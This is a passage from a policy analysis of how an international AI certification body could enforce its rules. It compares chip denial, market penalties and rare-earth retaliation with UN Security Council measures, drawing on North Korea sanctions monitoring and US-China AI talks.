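A safer rule would let a certificate lapse only after a failed audit, and even then two-thirds of the board could vote to keep it. In the weighted example, the United States couldn't save an ally that had failed with its own 40% of the vote alone, and China couldn't take the certificate from a rival that had passed. The board would still have to keep politics out of the audit, because the auditors' finding would decide most cases.

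Russia and China accepted snapback in advance, as part of a deal they wanted, and it applied to Iran rather than to them. The founders of an IAIO would have the best chance of agreeing on a similar rule before anyone knew which country would fail certification first, but the United States and China would each suspect that the other countries were targeting it.

### North Korea after the UN panel

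The veto can also end monitoring. In 2009 the Security Council created a panel of experts to report on violations of its sanctions on North Korea. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal, while 13 members voted for it and China abstained. The panel closed a month later.

The sanctions survived because they have no expiry date. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States could veto. The veto therefore protects sanctions in force, but it can also end anything that needs regular renewal. The committee in charge of the sanctions still makes routine changes, such as the one reported in Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026).

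In October 2024, eleven countries, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT). Its *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (September 2026) covers North Koreans whom their government sends to work abroad. The UN Security Council told all countries to send such workers home by the end of 2019. The team estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 are still abroad, in at least 17 countries, and that they earned the North Korean government $450–800 million in 2025. The team warned 35 governments before publication and printed replies that contained substantial new information.

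The team estimates that 20,000 to 70,000 of the workers are in China and 15,000 to 30,000 are in Russia, together about 98% of the total on both the low and high estimates. Both countries voted for these sanctions in 2017. According to the team, Russia now disguises some of the workers as students, and others make military drones there.

These findings have had some effect. In October 2026 the eleven countries and the European Union cited them in a statement welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). But the team depends on public sources and on what its member governments tell it. Unlike the old panel, it has no Russian or Chinese members, which makes its work easier to dismiss. North Korea calls it a "ghost group", according to Hou's *North Korea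 denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* (2026).

Trade in banned goods has grown too. A Seoul human rights group counted 3,756 sightings of large ships at five North Korean ports in 2025, up from 783 in 2019, according to AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). These counts don't show how much difference the panel made, because the ships may have carried legal cargo and the comparison starts more than four years before the veto.

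If a country refused IAIO auditors, governments could monitor its AI in the same way. They could find large data centres from satellite images and electricity use, and track chip sales through company records. But they would learn much less about what the chips were doing, because a photograph can show a ship loading coal but not whether a data centre is training a model or answering customers' questions.

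### Four countries under the scheme

The table assumes that the IAIO exists, that the main chip suppliers belong to it, and that the country in question has no certificate.

| Country | Who could deny what | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Small country with no AI industry | Members could deny it AI services and any future data centre | It would probably comply, with little gain in safety |
| Gulf country with large imported data centres | The United States could deny new chips, and American companies could end cloud services | Strong pressure within a few years, if the United States agreed |
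| China | Members could deny the remaining chips, foreign cloud access and markets for Chinese AI | Higher costs, probable retaliation and little change in policy |
| United States | Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands could deny chip manufacturing, memory and equipment | Severe if they did it, but they almost certainly wouldn't |

Most small countries don't buy many advanced chips, so losing access to foreign AI services would hurt them more than losing access to chips. They could get a certificate cheaply by letting the IAIO do their monitoring, but staying in good standing might still cost them more than it cost others. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the 2025 draft treaty, expects small countries to hesitate over the cost of monitoring because it is large compared with their economies. The main safety benefit would come later, if a company looking for loose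 rules wanted to build a data centre in a small country. Members could refuse to supply the company with chips before the data centre opened.

The Security Council could also act against a country without a veto, provided no permanent member protected it. The main advantage of the certification scheme in such a case is that enforcement wouldn't depend on whether a permanent member would protect the country.

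Chip denial has the most power over countries like the United Arab Emirates. The Emirati company G42 has American approval to buy the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s, which could complete 10^26 operations in 24 days at 40% of full speed. But without new chips, the country would soon fall behind.

Huawei couldn't easily fill the gap. Matching G42's allowance would take about 245,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, or a sixth of its expected production in 2026. The MIRI team argues that most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. If both refused to deal with a Gulf country until it obtained a certificate, the country would have no alternative supplier.

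Whether this happens depends almost entirely on the United States, the Emirates' main chip supplier. Emirati funds have invested in American AI companies, and the Emirates belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains. An American president might well decide that this relationship mattered more than the audit, and so spare the country that the scheme could best restrain.

The United States has already imposed most of this penalty on China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A threat to withhold the H200 as well would be weak, since Chinese buyers had placed few orders for it, according to Bessent.

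An offer to *restore* access to better chips would be a stronger incentive. But China has spent years reducing its need for American suppliers, and it would keep doing so if it expected the next American president to cancel the offer. Members could also shut out Chinese AI services. Chinese companies would lose customers, but that wouldn't stop anyone from using their published models.

China would help the scheme more as a member than as a target. The MIRI team says that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, any other country would find it virtually impossible to make state-of-the-art AI hardware. If China stays out, it can try to sell uncertified countries the chips that members deny them.

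In theory, the United States is vulnerable to a chip cutoff, because Nvidia's output would collapse if Taiwan and South Korea stopped supplying it with processors and memory.

It is hard to imagine Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands helping to deny chips to the United States over a failed audit. They depend on it for their defence, and Nvidia is one of their chip industries' best customers. Those industries also use American technology. For example, ASML's most advanced lithography machines need a light source from its subsidiary in California.

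Countries would have a better chance of restraining a veto holder by refusing one of its products than by trying to cut off the whole country. In March 2019, after the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, China grounded the plane on the 11th and the European Union on the 12th. The United States, which had defended the plane, followed on the 13th. It also cited new evidence, so foreign pressure may not have been decisive. Still, the case suggests that other countries can influence an American regulator by refusing a product they have good reason to think unsafe. They could do the same with a particular AI model.

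**France, the United Kingdom and Russia.** The scheme would give France and the United Kingdom less protection than they have now. They couldn't veto an American refusal to sell them chips, and neither makes advanced AI chips in quantity. France has some protection from the EU, because its neighbours couldn't restrict trade with it without breaking up their single market. Members have little left to deny Russia, which could also turn to China for help. Under certification, a country's protection would depend on its chips, markets and allies instead of the veto that five countries now share.

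### How China could deny back

China's best means of retaliation, its dominance in rare earths, has little to do with AI. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals, some of which manufacturers use in the strong magnets inside electric cars, wind turbines, missiles and chipmaking machines. China mined 61% of the world's major rare earths in 2024 and refined 91% of them, according to International Energy Agency figures in Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

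Since April 2025, Chinese exporters have needed a licence for each sale of seven of these metals, including dysprosium and terbium. In October 2025 China announced controls on five more and, for the first time, on some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Officials would also have reviewed case by case any sales for use in advanced chipmaking. China suspended the October rules after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, but the April controls still apply. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that the suspension now runs to 10 January 2027. A separate suspension of restrictions on mineral exports to the United States runs to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

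These controls would work well against an IAIO because China could choose whom to hurt. If Germany and Japan barred Chinese AI, China could delay rare-earth licences for their carmakers while supplying countries that kept their markets open. Both governments would face pressure from a large industry that had no interest in AI certification. In the simple enforcement model, the cost of carrying out the penalty would rise sharply for the members China picked.

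The threat of Chinese rare earth controls should weaken with time. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited by Global Rift, expects production of the two main magnet metals outside China to grow about 4.4-fold between 2024 and 2030, but still expects a 36% shortfall. Each time China restricts rare earths, other countries have more reason to find substitutes, as they do when the United States restricts chips.

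On 16 October 2026, China also published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including core techniques for large language models, AI chip design, and software that writes malicious code. The draft would ban some exports outright, such as models trained on the state's most sensitive data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

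China's draft rules on AI exports would give it little leverage over IAIO members. They exempt access through apps, websites and programming interfaces, as well as technology that is already public, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Members that had already barred Chinese AI would lose little if China refused to sell it to them.

China's proposed export controls could matter more to uncertified countries. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) explains that licensing could become easier for Chinese companies running their own data centres abroad and for exporters of open-source AI. A Chinese company could then more easily open a data centre in a country that Nvidia couldn't supply, if the company could find enough chips.

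China might instead restrict its best models. Reuters reported in July that Chinese officials had talked with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance about limiting foreign access to those models. This would probably help an IAIO, because downloadable Chinese models are one of the main reasons a country can do without a certificate.

### Where the talks between the United States and China stand

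The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). Bessent expected the November talks to include sharing testing methods, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

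Shared testing methods would be a useful start on the common standards an IAIO needs. The incident channel is less developed. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

At the summit Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, but the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting described no specific mechanism. The American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day, and China has promised to retaliate against such restrictions, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

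Linking AI to trade gives the United States and China something to bargain with, but trade talks would be a poor setting for certification. American officials might overlook a Chinese safety failure in return for soybean purchases, or invent one to get a better price for rare earths. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and the two presidents expect to discuss an extension in Miami in mid-December. Neither government has publicly proposed audits or agreed penalties for unsafe AI.

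### Market penalties and Council measures compared

| | Market penalties under an IAIO | Security Council measures |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Each member's own law | Binding on all UN members |
| Countries outside the scheme | No duty to take part | The same duty as everyone else |
| Speed | Months for an audit, then perhaps days | Days if the permanent members agree, otherwise possibly never |
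| Asset freezes | Not in the proposal | The Council can order them worldwide |
| Use of force | None | The Council can authorise it |
| Military AI | Exempt, though chip denial would affect it | The Council can restrict it |

The Council can act very quickly. It unanimously passed new sanctions on North Korea on 11 September 2017, eight days after the country tested a nuclear weapon. No IAIO audit would finish in that time. The IAIO would be faster only if a permanent member objected or the audit had already taken place.

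Market penalties and Security Council orders differ less in coverage than they seem to. American export law applies to many chips that foreign companies make with American technology, so a market penalty backed by the United States can reach companies in countries that never joined the IAIO. A Council order legally binds every UN member, but China and Russia host nearly all of North Korea's overseas workers despite having voted to send them home. A binding order still gives a reluctant government a legal reason to act and makes it harder to defend companies that don't comply.

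Governments can also freeze assets without the Council. In 2022 Western countries immobilised about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves under their own laws. IAIO members could likewise freeze the assets of a government that hid a dangerous AI project, but they could not freeze money held in a country that refused to take part. A Council order would at least make it unlawful for that country to release the funds.

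The Council's power to authorize force is harder to replace, because a failed audit would give members no legal ground for using force. An IAIO could supply evidence to the Council, but the permanent members could then veto the use of force.

Military AI is the scheme's largest gap for the countries that matter most. The Security Council has banned North Korea's ballistic missile programme and could restrict a military AI programme in the same way, but a permanent member could veto any restriction on its own programme. The IAIO would exempt military AI programmes from the start. Its members could slow these programmes by withholding chips, since armies use much the same chips as companies, but the United States and China are the countries least vulnerable to that. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but neither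 government has announced a way for the other to check its compliance.
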